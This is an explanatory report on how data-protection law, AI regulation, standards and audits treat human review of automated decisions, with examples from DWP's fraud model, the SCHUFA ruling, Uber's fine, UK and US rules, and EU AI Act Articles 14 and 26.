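# How AI Risk and Audit Frameworks Treat Human Judgement Around Automated Decisions

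## What people still decide when a decision is automated

Automated decision-making is the use of software to score, rank or decide cases that people once settled one at a time, such as applications for loans, jobs, visas or welfare payments. Some systems decide alone. Many others provide decision support, which means the software produces a score or recommendation and a person formally makes the decision. In both cases, people still choose whether to accept, adjust or overturn an output, make an exception, refer a hard case to someone more senior, or stop using the system. This report calls all of these choices *human judgement*. AI law usually uses the narrower term *human oversight*, which means that people monitor a system and can intervene. Lawmakers, standards bodies and auditors in Europe and North America have written a good deal about these systems, but they differ in how closely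 they deal with the people who make these choices.

In a hypothetical benefits office, a system scores 10,000 claims a year and flags 1,000 as suspect, but 300 of the flagged claimants are entitled to the money. Five officers review the flags, each handling about 200 a year, or four a week. If they accept every flag, those 300 people lose their payments. Careful review can reduce that number, but it can't catch fraud among the other 9,000 claims because nobody reviews them.

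The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a similar arrangement. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a machine-learning model scores the requests for fraud risk. An employee then approves or declines the high-risk requests. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, reports 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's most senior official as saying that over three years staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million.

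### The judgements around a flag

Most of the work is *case review*. An officer opens the file, compares the claim with bank records and letters, and decides whether the system's flag is correct. Setting aside an incorrect flag is an *override*. An *exception* can look the same from outside, but in that case the flag is correct and the officer departs from the rule because it fits the case badly. For example, the system might correctly flag a man who failed to report a change of address because he was in intensive care.

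Whether a caseworker overrides an automated decision may depend on more than the case file. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods, since managers tolerate only so many and places in a service run out. In each period she sees how much good an override would do, and she should use one only if that gain is at least the value of keeping it for later. Suppose she has one override left and two periods to go. If half of all cases would gain nothing from an override and the rest would gain 10 units of welfare on average, keeping the override for the last period has an expected value of 5, so she should use it now only for a gain of 5 or more. When a few rare cases would gain enormously, she does better to wait for one.

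Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Overrides shifted toward whichever type of placement had recently become available, and they peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. This evidence is descriptive. The researchers had to infer the standing rule from the data before they could count overrides, and staffing or intake schedules could also explain the Monday peak. Still, the evidence suggests that two similar households can get different decisions in different weeks, which would not be apparent from either household's file.

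*Escalation* means passing a case to someone with more authority. An officer may choose to do it, or the procedure may require it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers see a risk score on screen when they decide which child-welfare reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a procedure in which the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close a call without an investigation if any child in the report scores 18 or more for the risk of placement outside the home. This procedure favors the score, because workers need a second person's approval only when they go against a high one.

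Software can also start an escalation if it is designed to. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an officer and hand over the case when it meets circumstances outside its criteria, such as undocumented hardship. The EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen, because a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed, particularly if it has no explicit mechanism for deferring to a person.

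In an *appeal*, a claimant asks for another look at a decision already made. DWP claimants use the standard appeal route even if the model referred their case. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that people may not know that AI influenced a decision about them, and that a general account of how a system works may explain little about one case. To guard against bias, DWP withholds the risk rating from the reviewing employee and does not tell them that the model made the referral.

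Other judgements concern the system as a whole. Someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score above which a claim becomes a flag. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) sets out the arithmetic. Give a value to each of four outcomes: flagging a fraudulent claim (a true positive, TP), flagging an honest one (a false positive, FP), passing an honest one (a true negative, TN) and passing a fraudulent one (a false negative, FN). If p is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, a flag has the expected value p × TP + (1 − p) × FP, and a pass has the expected value (1 − p) × TN + p × FN. The flag is the better choice when

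p > (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

Suppose the two correct outcomes count as 0 and a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, so that FN is −4 and FP is −1. The threshold is then 1/5, so the office should flag any claim with more than a 20% chance of fraud. Swapping the values of FN and FP raises the threshold to 80%. The model stays the same, and the threshold rises only because someone has given more weight to an honest claimant's trouble relative to a missed fraud.

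Staffing also affects where an office sets its threshold. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) treats the threshold as a trade-off between missed cases, workload and disparities between groups, under a hard limit on what staff can handle. If one of the five officers leaves and the others still manage 200 flags each, the office has to raise its threshold until only 800 claims exceed it. Another 200 claims then go through without an officer checking them, even though the office's view of fraud hasn't changed.

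In *monitoring*, people review many cases together. In a fairness assessment from July 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP compared how often the model flagged different groups with how often staff then refused the flagged requests. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet staff refused both groups' flagged requests at equivalent rates. For some age groups, the model raised more flags and was right less often. DWP decided to retrain the model and judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep it running. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into concerns about nationality discrimination in the processing of advances and took no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

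DWP's decision to carry on is an example of the last kind of judgement, whether to *suspend use*. Suspension can be partial. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example in which a committee limits an AI tool for reading scans to certain groups of patients, while a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has gone wrong and reports the problem to the vendor.

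Most of these choices recur. An organisation decides once whether to adopt a system and where to set the first threshold, but it needs to reconsider the threshold when the caseload or the staff changes. Decisions about review, overrides, exceptions and escalation arise when the system flags cases, appeals arise when claimants bring them, and monitoring is repeated at intervals. An office may never suspend its system, but managers can consider doing so at any time while it runs, and if they never do, they have in effect decided to keep it running.

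### What the person is there for

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automation by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the individual decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that they rarely state what the person is supposed to do. The three law professors distinguish nine roles, which fit the benefits office as follows:

- Corrective: the officer improves the result. She may catch a factual error, adapt a correct result to unusual circumstances, or counteract a bias in the system.
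- Resilience: she keeps claims moving when the system breaks down, or shuts it off in an emergency.
- Justificatory: she gives the claimant reasons.
- Dignitary: the claimant deals with a person and is more than a data record.
- Accountability: someone is answerable for the outcome, fairly or not.
- Stand-in: her presence is proof that the office has done something about the risks of automation.
- Friction: she slows the process down.
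- "Warm body": her job survives.
- Interface: she enters the claimant's information and explains the result in ordinary language.

Most people have the corrective role in mind, and a case from Michigan gives some idea of its value. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud, charge people with it and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, so human review may not explain the whole gap.

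One officer can fill several roles, and Crootof and colleagues note that people often do. She cannot fill all nine well, because they require different powers and sometimes opposite conduct. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To give honest reasons, she needs to know how the system reached the result but doesn't need the power to change it. To absorb the blame, she needs neither that knowledge nor that power. Slowness is useful in an officer who is there to add friction but a fault in one who serves as an interface. The warm-body role protects the officer, while the corrective role protects the claimant, who might do better with more accurate software and fewer officers. Unless someone has decided which role comes first, nobody can say whether adding her to the process worked. The nine roles also leave out whoever sets the threshold, because that person takes no part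 in any single claim. This is one reason Crootof and colleagues want regulators to look at the whole system of people and software.

### Frameworks, standards, conformity assessments and audits

An organisation's duties depend on its role. A *provider* develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. If the benefits office buys its flagging system from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The provider decides what an officer sees on the screen and which buttons she has, while the deployer decides how many officers to hire and what happens to one who disagrees with the system too often. DWP lists no third party behind its model, so it is both provider and deployer.

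A *risk-management framework* is a guide to finding, rating and reducing risks. The best known for AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations adopt it voluntarily, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) rates a model as such guides typically do, by combining the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on the decision. That influence is modest if the officers check every flag against the evidence, but close to total if they accept flags without checking. An assessor who has only read the procedure may not know which they do.

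A *management system standard* sets out how an organisation should run its policies and processes. *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides these standards into Type A, which contain requirements, and Type B, which contain only guidance. An organisation can be certified only against Type A. The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is Type A, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) states that it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A certificate covers how the benefits office manages AI, but does not show that any individual claim was decided correctly.

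A *conformity assessment* checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Toys and lifts go through one, and the EU AI Act extends the practice to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in uses that the Act lists, such as hiring or credit. The assessment covers the system's design, including the features that let people oversee it under Article 14. Because it takes place before the system is in use, it can establish that an override button exists and works, but not how people will use it.

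An *audit* gathers evidence on whether an organisation or a system meets stated criteria. ISO separates internal audits, which it calls first-party, from external audits by a second or third party. Only a third-party audit can lead to a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 governs the bodies that certify organisations against the AI standard. According to iTeh Standards, a distributor of standards, the topics it covers include initial certification, later surveillance and recertification. The evidence an auditor asks for depends largely on the criteria. An auditor whose checklist includes an oversight procedure will ask to see the procedure, but may never ask for a sample of the officers' decisions.

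### The four questions

A judgement has *no named category* when the rules and procedures that apply to an office do not name it, whether in a definition, on a form or in an audit plan. Officers still make the judgement, but it appears in the records as something else, such as "case closed", so managers cannot easily count it or make anyone responsible for doing it well.

Four questions make this checkable: whether the rules name the judgement, whether they assign it to someone, whether anyone records it, and whether anyone tests it. The questions were written for this comparison and come from no law or standard, and an office could fail all four without breaking a rule. EDPS takes a different list from earlier research: an overseer needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. Those conditions concern whether the officer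 can judge well, while the four questions concern whether anyone else could find out if she did.

For example, the system flags a woman whose bank statement shows a £900 deposit that she left off her form. The officer reads the file, learns that the money was her sister repaying a loan, overrides the flag and approves the claim.

If the office's software offers only two buttons, "confirm" and "clear", officers have no separate way to record an override. The officer who found the sister's loan presses "clear" because the flag was wrong. The officer who made an exception for the man in intensive care also presses "clear", even though the flag was right. The provider can't tell from these responses which flags to fix.

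Assignment means that a particular person has the authority to override and knows it. Formal authority may not be enough. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used a profiling system to sort job seekers into three categories. Client advisors had the authority to change the result, but EDPS recounts that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Assigning the task to two people can also go wrong. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

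A useful record of the override would show who made it, when, what the system had produced and why the officer disagreed. The template includes the rationale for the decision to support accountability and audit. If the log contains only the word "clear", a manager who opens the file a year later cannot tell whether the officer looked into the deposit or was rushing to empty her queue.

Testing is the hardest of the four. The *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, does not show whether they changed the right ones. In the benefits office, where 300 of 1,000 flags are wrong, officers who made no mistakes would override those 300, a rate of 30%. Officers who picked 30% of the flags at random would have the same rate, but on average they would correct 90 of the wrong flags and cancel 210 of the right ones. To tell the two groups apart, someone has to re-examine a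 sample of decided files or slip in cases with known answers.

DWP mixes randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones, and from the comparison it reports that the model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. This tests the model on the assumption that employees decide correctly, because DWP counts a flag as right when an employee goes on to refuse the payment. DWP also trains the model on the outcomes of past requests. If employees wrongly refused a certain kind of claimant, the model would appear to do well on those claimants, and the next version could learn to flag more of them.

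## Human involvement as the line between regulated and unregulated decisions

Several laws on automated decisions cover only decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone, so an officer who reviews a flagged benefits claim may unknowingly determine which rules protect the claimant. When the system stops a payment by itself, the claimant can ask for information about the decision, a human reviewer and a chance to contest the result. Those rights no longer apply if the officer takes real part in stopping the payment. The same provisions do not govern how she should weigh the flag, when she should override it or how often she may be wrong.

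### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people keep at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

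Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee press "confirm" on each decision. In joint guidelines in 2018, European data-protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. This is the authorities' interpretation, since Article 22 does not define real involvement.

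The EU's Court of Justice faced a harder version of the problem in case C-634/21, in which one company produced a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies the score to lenders. One lender turned down an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving a poor score. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weight it gave to each factor, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

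In December 2023 the Court rejected SCHUFA's reading and held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated because it was *profiling*, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person from their data. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The score therefore counted as an automated decision in its own right wherever a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, OQ would have to seek an explanation from a lender that didn't have one, while SCHUFA, which did, would not have to give it.

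This approach depends much more on what happens to people with poor scores than on who reviews the score before the decision. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with a poor score, and the first refuses 990 while the second refuses 700. The first bank appears to draw strongly on the score, but its figures would be the same if a loan officer had carefully examined every file and agreed with the score 990 times. The Court set no percentage, so a lender that refuses 70% or 80% of such applications cannot be sure whether it draws strongly on the score.

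The ruling led a German administrative court to order SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculates individual scores, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article from the trade news site PPC Land. The Court's ruling does not bind judges in the UK, which had left the EU before it was issued and has since rewritten its version of Article 22.

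### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A supplies a definition that the EU GDPR lacks: a decision is solely automated if there was no *meaningful human involvement* in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

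Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

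The old article prohibited most significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, while the new ones permit most of them if the safeguards are in place. An organisation that doubts whether its human review counts as involvement therefore risks less by admitting that its decisions are automated. But to automate a decision that uses special category data, such as health records, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition combined with a contract or legal authority. The reviewer's involvement can still determine whether such a decision is lawful.

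The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter on scope, uses ADM as shorthand for solely automated decisions with significant effects. It gives five criteria, which ICO describes as non-exhaustive. For involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

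- review the decision at a point where the review can change the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If a supervisor in the benefits office checked 100 of the 1,000 flags and the system stopped the other 900 payments on its own, those 900 would be automated decisions. The review also has to happen before the decision takes effect. People who designed the system or entered the data do not count as reviewers, and neither do employees who look at a case only after a complaint. In the ICO's example of the latter, a bank's software sets credit limits and staff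 review a case only if the customer challenges the outcome.

Hogan Lovells, a law firm, calls the difference between *involvement* and *intervention* critical. Involvement happens while the decision is being made, and it determines whether the rules apply. Intervention is a safeguard that people can ask for after an automated decision. An employee's review of a file therefore takes the case out of the rules if it happens before a refusal, but the same review, with the same authority, helps the organisation comply with the rules if it happens afterwards.

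The draft names human involvement and describes the authority a reviewer needs. ICO also tells organisations to record how the person took part. However, none of the five criteria concerns accuracy. A well-trained officer with full authority could consider each file, wrongly confirm all 300 mistaken flags and still meet the criteria. ICO's example of meaningful involvement shows how little may be enough. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The example omits how long the manager spent, whether she asked the employee for an explanation and whether she had ever decided against a warning.

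The fourth criterion is hard to reconcile with DWP's practice of hiding the model's part in a referral from the employee who reviews it. The practice protects her from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated output. But she can't apply an understanding of the model's limitations to a referral if she doesn't know that the model made it. Arguably, her decision depends so little on the model that the criterion serves no purpose in this case, though the draft doesn't address this kind of review.

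The significance test can also have a perverse result. Suppose the benefits office pays its 9,000 unflagged claims automatically. The ICO treats approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, as a decision with legal effect, so the 9,000 people who were paid would have the Article 22C safeguards. The 1,000 people whose claims an officer reviewed would not, even if she wrongly refused them.

Parliament avoided this result in the parallel rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Sections 50A to 50D define a solely automated decision in the same way but cover only adverse effects. They also let an authority dispense with the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may then be unaware of both the decision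 and the review.

ICO has not yet settled its position. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026), and ICO's publication timetable puts the final guidance in winter 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still refers to its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due later. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts must take the code into account in relevant cases, and that ICO must have regard to it when enforcing the law. Ordinary guidance carries less weight, so the five criteria would matter more if ICO included them in the code.

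### "Decision support" as a label

In the meantime, organisations judge for themselves whether their reviewers are meaningfully involved. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for the guidance, has some evidence of how they do this. In a 2024 government survey, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using ADM, rising to 10% of large firms. ICO observes that many organisations classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support", because a decision counts as ADM only if no human is meaningfully involved. It infers that true ADM is uncommon because many systems retain some human involvement.

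That inference holds only if organisations apply the labels correctly, and ICO's work on hiring gives reason to doubt that they do. ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). Its main finding was that many employers who automate recruitment are likely to be making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers took part voluntarily, and ICO states that the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation, so it can't show how common the problem is across the country. It may also understate the problem, since employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more confident about their compliance than others.

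The ICO also found that employers need to apply human involvement consistently to all candidates at a given stage. For example, an employer's software might rank 500 applicants, and a recruiter might carefully read only the top 50 applications. The software supports her decisions about those 50, but nobody considers the rejections of the other 450. The legal test applies to each decision, so describing the whole system as decision support hides this difference.

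Surveys also use "automated decision-making" inconsistently. The impact assessment cites a Bank of England finding that 75% of UK financial firms used AI in 2024 and that 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, although only 2% were fully autonomous. The 55% must therefore include many systems in which people play some part, and the UK GDPR's definition would exclude any in which that part is meaningful. In another government survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI.

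### The Uber fine

A regulator can reject an organisation's account of its human review, as the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), did with Uber in August 2026. The AP fined the company €824,990,000 over how it had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began in 2020, when a human rights association in France complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It passed to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

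Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, lists behaviour the company treated as signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised fares. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, and low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority classed all these deactivations as automated individual decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". They had significant effects because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber. The fine also covers a failure to inform drivers adequately, and PPC Land notes that the authority's summary doesn't divide the amount between the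 two findings.

Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. Even if this is accurate, the review took place after the driver had stopped earning. The AP treated the temporary suspension as a decision in its own right, so a later review could not count as involvement in it. The AP also found that software had permanently removed some drivers for low ratings, while Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivations. The company calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

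Since the AP found no human involvement at the relevant point, its decision gives little guidance on how much would have been enough. An earlier case gives more guidance, because two courts disagreed about the same human reviews. In 2021 an Amsterdam district court accepted that Uber employees took a real part in deactivating drivers accused of fraud. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the judges rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument and found the reviews to be only a symbolic act. In October 2023 Uber was still not complying with the ruling, and the court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties.

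PPC Land reports that the AP tried to describe the line in general terms in a March 2025 consultation draft, which argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. Checking the second requirement takes evidence of what reviewers did when the algorithm was wrong, not just a job description.

Uber had built its own software, which made it both provider and deployer under the AI Act. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, points out that Article 22 of the GDPR does not use this division of roles. It places the duty on the organisation that makes the decision, whoever wrote the code, and after SCHUFA this can include a company that only supplies a score.

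In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22, the provision behind the fine, from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the proposal would also clarify that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Human involvement would still determine which decisions the rules cover, but organisations could more easily justify automating them.

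### California, Colorado and the AI Act

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or employment, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a loan officer does all this, the rules do not require the lender to notify the applicant in advance, offer a chance to opt out or explain how the technology works.

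An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that wording in 2025 after businesses objected to the breadth of the rules. Under that draft, a lender whose staff gave great weight to a score would have owed applicants these rights however diligent the staff were. Under the final text, the lender owes them only if the staff's involvement does not meet the definition. California's definition is stricter than the UK draft in one respect, because the reviewer must consider relevant information beyond the output. Neither definition includes a measure of how often the reviewer should be right.

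Colorado's privacy rules, in force since July 2023, make finer distinctions by dividing automated processing into three kinds. *Solely automated* processing has no human review. In *human reviewed* processing, a person looks at the case without giving it meaningful consideration. In *human involved* processing, a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the outcome. Consumers can opt out of the first two kinds when profiling feeds into important decisions, such as those on credit or housing. A company can refuse an opt-out request for the third kind, but, unusually, it must then explain in plain language the logic of the profiling and the role the person played.

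Colorado's separate 2024 AI Act based its threshold on the system's output. As passed, the Act covered systems that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in one, which includes systems that assist a decision and can alter its outcome. Adding a human reviewer would not have taken such a system out of scope. Lawmakers postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect. The text of New York City's hiring law is similar, since it covers tools that substantially assist a human decision.

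The EU's AI Act also contains a threshold, but the provider applies it before the system goes on sale. Under Article 6(3), a system intended for one of the Act's listed uses escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four conditions has to hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
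- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the wording of a draft.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that shows where a teacher's marks depart from her usual pattern is an example.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating documents for an assessment.

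A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

The benefits office could not use the Article 6(3) exemption for its flagging system, because scoring claimants for fraud is profiling. Excellent human review would not change this, since the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. This protects claimants from an office that exaggerates its human review. But a translation tool may qualify for the exemption and still do harm. If it turns "my sister repaid me" into "my sister paid me", an officer may refuse the claim because of the error. When assessing whether a task is preparatory, the provider can't anticipate how closely each officer will check the translation.

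### Whether the line is in the right place

One argument for a human-involvement threshold is that regulation should be proportionate. Many decisions now involve some software. If any use of it triggered notices and rights to contest, a manager who checks attendance data before speaking to an employee would have the same duties as a platform that dismisses people automatically. Rules on automated decisions address the danger that nobody listened to the person affected or could have changed the result. Where somebody listened and could have changed it, the ordinary rules for human decisions may be enough.

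A threshold can also encourage organisations to take review seriously. Suppose that properly reviewing a flag in the benefits office takes 30 minutes. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 500 hours a year, but the office would not have to notify claimants, handle their representations or arrange human intervention afterwards. If those tasks would take more than 500 hours, the office has a financial reason to hire competent officers and give them real authority. Claimants would benefit too, because a mistake does less harm if an officer corrects it before the payment stops rather than on appeal.

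Unless somebody checks, however, an office can claim the exemption by only appearing to review decisions. Officers who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 33 hours. If the office described their work in the same terms, it would save the other 467 hours and claim the same exemption. Claimants would struggle to expose this, because an office that considers itself outside the rules will not send them the information that Article 22C requires. The Uber drivers had support from a human rights association and from a digital-rights group that helped them seek data about the decisions. Even so, about six years passed between their complaint and the fine, and the appeal is still to come.

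Even genuine human review can miss errors. In Michigan's unemployment system, 44% of the fraud findings that a person had reviewed were wrong. If a threshold like the UK's had applied there and the reviewers had met it, the people they wrongly accused would have lost the specific right to contest an automated decision. The threshold treats human involvement as a substitute for safeguards, which makes sense only if involvement reliably prevents mistakes, and none of these laws requires an organisation to show that it does.

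People whose cases fall outside Article 22 keep other protections. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office and a law firm, argues that many of these automated decisions will still be subject to duties of human review and transparency under wider data-protection law or public-sector rules. A benefits claimant can ask for her personal data, complain of discrimination or use the ordinary appeal, and British public bodies have a separate duty to inquire into the relevant facts before they decide. A private lender or employer has no equivalent public-law duty, so an applicant it rejects has more to lose if a brief glance at her file counts as meaningful involvement.

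## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and its draft standard

The EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. If an officer plays a real part in the decision to stop a benefit payment, the case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system that flagged the claim is still a high-risk AI system subject to the Act's rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it. Both were due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027. To see what they would require, suppose the hypothetical benefits office is in an EU country and buys its flagging system from a software company.

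### What the provider must build

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, has five paragraphs. The first requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The second gives the purpose of this oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

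Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider chooses the measures, and can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could require an officer to enter a reason before confirming a flag. It could also write in the instructions that a second officer should check one flag in 20.

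The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

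The officer whose claimant had received £900 from her sister would need at least three of these. She would have to know that the system can't distinguish a repaid loan from income, treat the flag as a reason to look into the claim, not as a finding of fraud, and have a way to override the flag.

Article 14 lists five things an overseer must be *able* to do, but it doesn't require her to do any of them well. If two offices buy the same system and each receives 300 wrong flags a year, officers in one might correct 270 of them and officers in the other none. The product would still comply with Article 14 in both offices or in neither, because the company sold both the same screens, warnings and buttons.

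This is reasonable because the provider has to show that its system complies before selling it, and it can't control how the customer's employees will behave. Similarly, a carmaker has to fit working brakes, but traffic law governs whether drivers use them. The comparison only helps, though, if the Act's rules for deployers govern how employees use the system, as traffic law does for drivers.

The fifth paragraph comes closest to regulating the judgement itself, but it covers only remote biometric identification systems. The Act defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). An example is a stadium camera that compares visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans. The stadium may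 not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Having two reviewers check a match separately can reduce the chance that both confirm a false one. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only about one in 100. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. A blurred image could still mislead both reviewers when they work separately, so the actual rate is probably somewhere in between. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

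### What the deployer must do

The conformity assessment does not cover the deployer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the official text as of May 2026, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The benefits office would therefore need officers who understand both the benefit rules and the system, and who may clear a flag without asking permission. A manager who banned overrides, as some did in Poland's employment services, would deny them the authority that the article requires.

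The article doesn't define "support", which could include enough time to read a file. That time would matter to an officer whose workload rose from four flags a week to four an hour. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, criticise the Act for not expressly requiring sufficient time. They accept that a law covering so many uses could not set a number of minutes, but argue that it could have required enough time for the system in question.

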